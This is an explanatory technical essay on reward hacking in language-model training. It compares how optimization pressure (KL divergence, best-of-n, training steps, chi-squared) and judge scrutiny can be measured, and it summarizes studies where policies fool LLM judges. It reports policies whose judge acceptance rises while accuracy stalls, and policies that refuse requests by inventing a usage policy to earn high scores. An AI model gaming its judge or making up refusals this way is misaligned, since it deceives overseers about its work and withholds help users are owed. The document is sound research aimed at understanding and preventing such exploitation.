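# Measuring policy optimization pressure and judge scrutiny on a common scale

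## What is being compared, and what a common scale would have to do

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks, a short program can score the answers by comparing a number with an answer key or running a test suite. Where no such program exists, developers often use another language model. The model in training is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the judge. A judge may be a reward model trained to output a score, or an ordinary chat model prompted to give a verdict.

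Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so a policy can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimization. It should depend on optimization pressure (how strongly training has pushed the policy towards a high score) and judge scrutiny (how closely the judge examines each answer). Calling a judge too weak for a given amount of training assumes that pressure and scrutiny can be measured on a common scale, and that the ratio between them predicts when exploitation begins.

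### A policy that learns to be believed

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judge, whose weights stay fixed, reads the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer, and judges the final answer correct or incorrect. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.69 to 0.90 over 150 training steps, while the share that were correct went from 0.61 to 0.59.

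To check whether this training recipe can teach anything, Wang ran it again with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 (interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the recipe can improve that policy, but training under the judge produced no detectable improvement. Under the same judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. This result looks more dramatic but is weaker evidence, because training with the answer key didn't detectably improve that policy either.

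Most of the wrong answers that judges accept are fluent. In one problem about how many pictures three children drew in total, the policy correctly works out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scores the solution 0.82 out of 1.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same pattern with a different procedure, in which one model writes answers, judges them without a reference and then trains on its own preferences. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by suppressing the model's written reasoning, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about ordinary training. But when exact match with the answer key replaced the judge as the reward, the inflation disappeared.

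### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score the judge gives, and the gold reward is the score that stands for what the developer really wants. For grade-school maths, the gold reward is easy to obtain because an answer key exists and the experimenter can hide it from both models. It still contains some errors. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the answer-reading program had marked wrong, and found that the program was mistaken in 5.7% of them.

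Human opinion is the natural gold standard for open-ended writing, but it is expensive to collect because the effects are small and tracing a whole curve takes many measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model can score any answer at any point in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, copied the design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, as the gold judge. They wanted a strong model whose reasoning they could read and that came from outside the Qwen3 family, to which their trained judges belonged.

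Any date given for the onset of exploitation is relative to a gold standard, and a larger model used as that standard can also be exploited. Some of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, making up a usage policy that forbade it and then declaring the refusal appropriate. A study that relied only on a plot of gold reward would report no exploitation here. Gao and colleagues concede a version of this problem when they note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

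### Best-of-n and GRPO

Best-of-n is the simplest way to apply pressure. The policy samples n answers to a prompt, the judge scores all of them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter increases the pressure by raising n. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of containing a trick that the judge scores above every honest answer. The selected answer then contains the trick 1% of the time at n = 1 and about 63% of the time at n = 100.

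GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does change the weights. At each step the policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often eight; each one is a rollout. The judge scores them, and the method subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, the rollout's advantage, sets how far the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Because the scoring is relative, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge rejects more of the others in its group. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of eight as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If it accepts one answer of eight, that answer gets 2.47; if it accepts six, each gets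 0.54. A wrong answer that the judge accepts on a hard problem can thus get more than four times the advantage it would get on an easy one. The updated policy then generates the next group, so the judge's errors can compound, as they cannot in best-of-n. Older recipes add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many recipes for training reasoning now switch that penalty off, and both Wang and Lyu's team trained without it.

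### Four definitions of onset

Studies of when exploitation begins do not agree on what counts as beginning.

Gao and colleagues use the peak of the gold reward as their landmark. The gold reward first rises with optimization, then falls, and past the peak further optimization does net harm. By then, the judge's errors have usually been inflating the proxy for some time. This landmark also requires an initial rise. In Wang's runs accuracy never rose detectably, so there is no meaningful peak.

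Wang instead tracks the wrong answers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Since every judge accepts some from the start, Wang computes a fooled fraction

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR₀ is the rate at step 0. It runs from 0 (no worse than at the start) to 1 (the judge accepts every wrong answer). Onset is the first step at which h reaches a threshold on two consecutive five-step windows. The threshold matters a good deal. For the 1.5-billion policy under the 7-billion judge, estimated onset comes at about step 45 with a threshold of 0.3 and about step 90 with 0.5. Under a 1.5-billion judge the two dates are 17 and 21. Changing the threshold therefore changes how much better the larger judge looks.

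Lyu and colleagues measure the onset of each type of exploit separately. Their judges see a reference answer, but some still accept recognizable junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". An exploit's onset is the point at which wrong outputs of that type that the judge accepts have risen, as a share of all outputs, by at least 0.05 since step 0 at two consecutive evaluations. This definition is precise, but it only catches exploits for which someone has written a detector, so it would miss the child's pictures that add up to 31.

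Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measure the judge's agreement with ground truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. An MCC of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The paper defines reward hacking operationally as a decline in MCC during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead counts an answer as a hack if its proxy reward is at least 0.8 and its gold reward is below 0.1, and puts onset at the first checkpoint with a sustained hack rate of 0.25.

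An invented training run shows how far apart the four can fall. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, and an evaluation every 20 steps gives these figures:

| Step | Accuracy (gold) | Acceptance (proxy) | FPR | Fooled fraction h | One exploit's share | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
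| 40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 120 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 140 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 160 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Agreement with ground truth starts to fall after step 20, and the gold reward peaks at step 60. The single exploit passes its 0.05 mark at step 80. The fooled fraction reaches 0.3 at step 100 and 0.5 at step 140. These dates differ by up to a factor of seven even though the run itself is unambiguous, so there is no reason to expect a critical ratio fitted to one definition to hold for another. The order can also change, since a run dominated by one junk string could pass the 0.05 mark much earlier.

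MCC also depends on how many answers are correct, not only on how often the judge errs. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy's accuracy genuinely rises from 0.5 to 0.9, MCC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 although the judge is as reliable as before. This is a minor concern in the baseline runs of Kenton and colleagues, because accuracy declined along with MCC while the reward kept rising. On a run where accuracy rises, a falling MCC alone would not establish that the policy is exploiting the judge.

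### Inputs, distances and outcomes

Pressure and scrutiny can be measured by inputs, distance or outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Input measures count the resources used. For the policy, these include training steps, rollouts, the n of best-of-n, or the arithmetic operations behind them. For the judge, they include its parameter count, the tokens it writes before a verdict, or the number of verdicts per answer. Distance measures track how far the policy has moved, usually as KL divergence from the starting policy. The judge has no obvious counterpart, because judges in these experiments mostly stay frozen. Outcome measures track how often the judge errs. Examples are its false positive rate (FPR) and its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

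In practice, the kinds do not always change together. A developer can double the judge's reasoning tokens without changing its FPR. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the reward. A small, well-aimed shift can also change a policy's behaviour substantially.

Outcome measures come closest to what everyone cares about, and they carry a danger of circularity. Zhou writes the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy as

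$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

with a for accuracy and FNR for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. At step 160 of the invented run this gives 0.66 × 0.72 − 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.44, which is indeed 0.78 minus 0.34. It is an identity. Anyone who measures the FPR at step 160 and then "predicts" a large gap at step 160 has predicted nothing. An FPR from before training is another matter, since the later course of the run could prove it uninformative.

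### What a common scale would have to pass

On a common scale, equal values should have equal effects. If a best-of-n run and a GRPO run both have a pressure of 8, they should affect the same judge about equally, and a scrutiny of 8 should protect equally well whether the judge is a Llama or a Qwen model. This requirement is demanding. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect. Wang's judges, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters and came from three model families, had final fooled fractions ranging from 0.37 to 0.85.

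Both sides also have to be measurable before training or early in it. Developers use judges mostly where ground truth is missing, and Kenton and colleagues observe that practitioners in that situation cannot tell when hacking begins. A scale that needs gold labels throughout a run is of little use to them. A modest labelled audit before training is more realistic. Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 471 problems and drew 4,000 samples from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates.

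Last, a ratio has to be stated as a number, with onset defined, and has to predict onset on runs that were not used to fit it. A correlation between pressure and exploitation is not enough. Two earlier tests are good examples to follow. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for best-of-n after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then checked it at n = 60,000. Lyu and colleagues specified a window of steps for the onset before starting the run. The number of new cases also matters. Wang tested a predictor on three unseen judges, and a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six.

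A shared unit does not by itself meet any of these requirements. Suppose two judges use the same number of operations per verdict, but one accepts 5% of wrong answers of some type and the other accepts 50%. Against the same policy, the ratio of training compute to judging compute is identical, yet the second judge initially rewards that type of error ten times as often. A shared unit also doesn't make a quantity available in advance. KL divergence is measured in nats, but nobody may know how many nats an unfinished run will use. Even when the units cancel, the resulting ratio doesn't show where exploitation starts. Only data from runs can establish that threshold. If they did, and the threshold held on new runs, the units would hardly matter, and even an awkward measure such as training steps per point of judge AUC would work.

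## KL divergence, best-of-n count and training steps as measures of pressure

KL divergence is the natural candidate for a shared unit of pressure because it applies to both best-of-n selection and training. The best-of-n count and the number of training steps each apply to only one of these.

### KL divergence

For one prompt, the KL divergence of the optimized policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

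$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Researchers average it over prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that 99% of the time a policy gives an honest answer, and 1% of the time it gives a trick answer that fools the judge. After optimization, it gives each half the time. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the original is 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 = 1.61 nats. The only positive term comes from the trick answer, whose probability rose fiftyfold. Swapping the two policies gives 0.64 nats, so the order matters. In this literature, the optimized policy comes first.

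The definition of KL divergence doesn't include the judge's score, so the result would still be 1.61 nats if the rare answer had been a better solution instead of a trick.

### Best-of-n in nats

Best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank the answers to a prompt by the judge's score, and give each answer a quantile u, the probability that a fresh sample from the starting policy scores lower. If no two answers tie and every single answer is very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the starting policy. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore

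$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals −1/n. The table also gives d, the square root of KL, which becomes useful below.

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

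Once n is large, multiplying n by ten adds about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence. The quality of the judge doesn't affect this measure. An excellent judge and one that assigns every answer a fixed random number both give 1.40 nats at n = 10.

For years researchers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and its base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound for a language model with finitely many answers. Their counterexample is a model that gives two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. At n = 10 the formula gives about twice the true value.

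The formula's error comes from repeated samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 10 and δ = 0.0001, that is 0.018 nats, which is negligible. Long answers usually satisfy the condition for a small δ, because any exact string of several hundred tokens is very improbable, but short factual answers don't. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about n = 20 for Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

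The formula also fails when answers tie, which matters for judges that only accept or reject. Once one sample passes, more samples add nothing, so as n grows, the selected answer's distribution approaches the starting policy restricted to accepted answers. If the judge accepts a share w of the answers to a prompt, KL can't exceed log(1/w). That limit is 0.36 nats for a judge that accepts 70% of answers and 4.6 nats for one that accepts 1%. The formula gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000, which is too high in both cases.

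### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues made the first extensive measurements of how gold reward changes with KL. They used GPT-3 models as policies and judges, and general instructions as prompts. In the main experiment, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and each proxy reward model was trained on 90,000 comparisons in which the answer that the gold model scored higher was always labeled as preferred. They optimized the policy against each proxy using either best-of-n or PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that predates GRPO) with no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's mean was 0.

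With d for the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In both formulas, the coefficient α controls the early gain and β the later decline, but their values differ between the two. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold there. The versions they tried without this defect extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

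Taking the square root makes sense because, for small changes in a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so d is proportional to the change itself. Expected reward also has a limit that depends on d. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if the true rewards of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). Best-of-10 with a perfect judge comes close to this limit, gaining 1.54σ out of a possible 1.67σ.

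Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients separately. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimization would partly select for noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They associate this loss with α. When the gold reward does fall, they think the main cause is answers unlike those the judge was trained on, and they associate this failure with β. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true when answers get very long.

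Larger judges have a smaller β under both methods. For best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with judge size, and all these trends are roughly logarithmic in the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits judges of every size.

The amount of training data matters as well as the judge's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size were barely better than chance. Running through the same data four times made no difference to the gold reward, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, even if they differed in size and amount of data. They call their support for this weak, but if they are right, held-out loss, which can be measured before optimization, could replace both size and amount of data.

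Policy size had surprisingly little effect on the KL at which gold reward peaked or on the gap between proxy and gold reward. Both were nearly the same for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion one, although the larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a better position. This gives some support for using KL as a unit of pressure, but the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

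### Where the peak falls

The peaks follow from setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β, so

$$d^*=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\exp\left(\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}-2\right),\qquad R^*=\beta d^*$$

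A caption in the appendix of Gao and colleagues' paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that expression is the location of the maximum.

Gao and colleagues publish the coefficients as plots without a table of values, so the peak KL of their actual judges can only be read off roughly. Invented coefficients are enough to show how the formulas behave:

| Method | Judge | α | β | Peak d | Peak KL (nats) | Peak gold reward |
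|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | smaller | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-n | larger | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | smaller | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | larger | 1.00 | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

For best-of-n, the peak moves from about n = 25 to about n = 1,400. For reinforcement learning, lowering β by a fifth nearly triples the peak KL. Small errors in the coefficients are magnified in the same way. Estimating α/β as 2.75 when it is 2.5 makes the predicted peak KL 65% too high.

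These formulas are the earliest measured relation between pressure and scrutiny. For best-of-n, if d is the pressure and α/(2β) is the scrutiny, the gold reward peaks when the ratio of pressure to scrutiny is 1. This is true by construction, because α and β are fitted to the same curve whose peak they locate. The relation becomes a prediction only if the coefficients come from somewhere else, for instance from fitting them on small judges and extrapolating to a larger one. Because the coefficients vary smoothly with judge size, this is plausible within a family of judges trained on the same data. It doesn't help with a judge from another family or a chat model prompted to give verdicts.

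Gao and colleagues also calculate what happens if developers retrain the judge k times on fresh data during training, assuming the coefficients stay the same and each stage covers a distance d/k. The gold reward becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), which peaks at k times the old distance. Two policies equally far from the start could then have very different gold rewards, depending on how many times the judge was retrained. The calculation also assumes that distances add up across stages, and the experiments did not test it.

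### The same curve without a separate judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests for overoptimization in methods that never train a reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers that people have ranked. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy. A constant in the loss controls how far the policy may drift.

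"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" reports results for Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. Each method was run with seven values of the constant that sets the strength of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, the paper uses a win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's own. The win rate rose with KL and then fell. With a loose constraint, runs often reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

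The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the logarithm that distinguishes the two formulas made no visible difference here. The hump shape therefore generalizes better than either specific formula.

Model size mattered more than it did in Gao and colleagues' study. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further under the same constraint and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better. This may be because these methods use the policy's own probabilities as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger judge. If so, the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

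Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately this built-in reward model ranked pairs of answers. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, a weak relation disappeared when they compared models of the same size. This counts against using ranking accuracy as a simple measure of judge scrutiny, at least when the judge and the policy are the same network.

### One KL value, different effects

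KL divergence measures optimization pressure best when the optimization method stays the same. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the way reinforcement learning's changes to the policy accumulate from step to step, while best-of-n stays close to the starting policy.

Even two sampling methods with the same KL can differ slightly in proxy reward and greatly in the number of samples they need. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a threshold score. If a share w of the starting policy's answers reach the threshold, the KL from that policy is log(1/w), and the judge scores the accepted answer above a random one from that policy with probability 1 − w/2. Setting w = 0.246 gives 1.40 nats, the same as best-of-10. The threshold method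 then wins 88% of the time and needs about 4 samples on average, while best-of-10 wins 91% of the time and needs 10.

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as an alternative measure. When they plotted gold reward against it, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward. But proxy reward is also a flawed common scale, because different judges score in different units and a lenient judge gives high scores under very little pressure.

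KL can also grow through changes that don't matter. Suppose a policy used to open its answers with any of eight greetings, equally often, and now always uses the same one. That change alone adds log 8, or 2.08 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-10. Sharper sampling also raises KL, even with no judge involved. If the next token has three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, halving the sampling temperature changes these to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 and adds 0.057 nats. Over 200 such tokens, the total is 11.4 nats, which is more than the KL of best-of-60,000.

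The temperature example works because KL accumulates over tokens. The KL between two distributions of complete answers is the sum of the KL at each token, averaged over the answers that the optimized policy gives (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, use this in a proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart*). The same shift per token therefore adds ten times as much KL in a 2,000-token solution as in a 200-token one. If training makes answers longer, KL will grow even when the shift per token stays constant. Averages per token avoid this, but they don't give the total without the answer length: 0.05 nats per token is 5 nats in a 100-token answer and 100 nats in a 2,000-token one. KL values are hard to compare unless papers state the answer length and whether KL is per token or per answer. The KL of best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it depends only on n.

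### Rare tricks and heavy-tailed errors

So far the worry has been that KL can be large while nothing important changes. The opposite case is more dangerous. Imagine a trick that the starting policy produces once in a million answers. A policy that now uses it in 10% of its answers, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of only 1.06 nats:

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.000001}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999999}=1.15-0.09=1.06$$

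Best-of-10 has a higher KL, 1.40 nats, but would return that trick only about once in 100,000 prompts. For best-of-n to return it 10% of the time, n would have to be about 105,000, which gives a KL of 10.6 nats. Reinforcement learning would still have to find the trick, which takes about a million rollouts from the starting policy on average, and KL doesn't measure how likely training is to find it.

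When scores are unbounded, a small KL divergence from the starting policy may not limit the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the judge's error. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any target value of U and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential decay as t grows.

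The proof moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 1/t:

| t | Share above t at the start | Share above t afterwards | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 |

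The gain levels off at 1.5 while the KL shrinks towards zero. If the probability were raised to 100/t, the gain would approach 150 and the KL would still shrink to zero as t grew. If the extreme scores come from the judge's errors and V has light tails, this policy is hardly better than the starting one. With a normally distributed reward, by contrast, a KL of 0.013 nats allows a gain of at most 0.16 standard deviations.

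Whether this happens in practice depends on the judge. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random token sequences and, for the larger one, answers generated by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored only modestly higher and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by less than 0.03. This is weak evidence of safety, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A judge that scores answers between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to accept-or-reject judges, but the one-in-a-million trick still does.

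Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty lets true value grow without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But Gao and colleagues saw true value fall, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed and the judge makes large errors only on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for very high scores then picks those mediocre answers, because only they have large errors. The judge is correct on average at every level of quality, but strong optimization brings no benefit. This failure can't be detected from a measure of distance alone, because it depends on which answers the judge gets wrong.

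### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose chi-squared divergence as a better limit on optimization:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), while chi-squared averages the ratio, so an answer that has become a million times more likely counts for far more in chi-squared. For the trick that rose from one in a million to 10%, chi-squared is about 10,000. For best-of-10 it is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or 4.3, even though the trick has the lower KL.

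The measure also comes with a guarantee that includes the quality of the judge. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on answers from the starting policy. Measuring each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This comes closer to a common scale than anything else in this section. The developer can estimate r before training from a modest set of labelled answers and monitor the other quantities during training without gold labels. As long as the proxy gain exceeds the square root term, the policy is at least as good as the initial policy.

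However, the guarantee stops applying early. For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores, the expected proxy gain is 1.54 at n = 10, 2.51 at n = 100 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. At these values, the inequality guarantees no harm only if the correlation exceeds 0.67, 0.93 and 0.99 respectively. Actual harm may begin much later or never. If proxy and true reward are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.5, best-of-100 improves the true reward by 1.25 standard deviations, yet the bound allows a loss of about 7. The bound can therefore be used to rule out net harm from exploitation, but not to determine when harm begins.

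Chi-squared also handles harmless changes worse than KL does, because χ² + 1 multiplies across tokens while KL adds. In the temperature example, one token contributes a factor of 1.108 to χ² + 1, so 200 such tokens give a chi-squared of about 800 million. Long answers can therefore produce huge values for reasons unrelated to the judge.

In practice, the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model, used a larger one as the true reward, and tried many penalty strengths. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best settings, both penalties prevented this drop, reaching medians over five seeds of 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The difference is about half the standard deviation across the KL seeds (0.27), although the chi-squared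 runs varied less (0.07).

### Training steps

Steps are the easiest measure to record, and within a single recipe they track distance reasonably well. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grows roughly in proportion to steps. The choice of unit still affects how large a difference between judges looks. In Wang's runs, the larger judge delayed onset from step 17 to step 45, which is 2.6 times as many steps. If KL grew quadratically in those runs too, onset came at about 7 times the KL.

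Step counts are not comparable between training recipes, because the learning rate affects how far each update moves the policy. If d is proportional to steps, doubling the learning rate roughly doubles d after the same number of steps and quadruples KL. The step at which onset occurs therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the judge.

The effect of a training step depends on batch size. A larger batch averages over more rollouts, so more of the random error in each update cancels and successive steps point more consistently in the same direction. Consistent steps move the policy a distance proportional to their number, while purely random steps would move it only in proportion to the square root of their number. A larger batch also uses more compute per step. Some recipes make several updates, say four, from each batch of rollouts, which may count as one step in one study and four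 in another.

With a strong enough KL penalty, KL levelled off in the runs of Gao and colleagues, and further steps hardly moved the policy. The gold reward depended only on the KL that a run had reached, so the penalty acted like stopping early. Step 500 may therefore be no further from the initial policy than step 200 when there is a penalty, but more than six times as far in KL when there is none, as in the runs by Wang and by Lyu's team. PPO also restricts how far each update can move from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL even when the explicit penalty is zero. Larger policies may also move less per step, since Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

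With GRPO, steps may not be comparable even within one run. If the judge gives all eight rollouts for a prompt the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With an accept-or-reject judge that accepts half the answers to each prompt, this happens for fewer than 1% of prompts. If the acceptance rate rises to 90% during training, it happens for 43% of them, so a late step gets a training signal from about half as many prompts as an early one.

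Steps to onset can still rank judges in an experiment that changes only the judge and keeps the policy, data and optimizer settings fixed. However, the step count doesn't transfer to another laboratory's training setup unless the study also reports KL.

### When more samples start to hurt

Gao and colleagues get the best n from a fitted curve, while *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025; ICML 2026) derives one from the judge's errors in a simplified model. The policy is a linear regression that predicts a number with some uncertainty. The system draws k predictions, and the judge scores each by how close it is to the judge's estimate of the right number, which may be wrong. The system then picks one at random, favouring high scores to a degree set by a temperature T. At T = 0 this is best-of-k, and at very high T the scores hardly matter.

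If the judge's target is close enough to the truth, drawing more samples always reduces the error. If it is far enough away, error falls at first and then rises. Write s for the standard deviation of the predictions, t for T/(2s²), and Δ for the distance between the average prediction and the judge's target. When the average prediction is correct, the formula that Halder and Pehlevan derive for weak selection (large t) reduces to

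$$k^*\approx\frac{4}{3}\cdot\frac{t_*}{t_*-t},\qquad t_*=3\left(1+\frac{\Delta^2}{s^2}\right)$$

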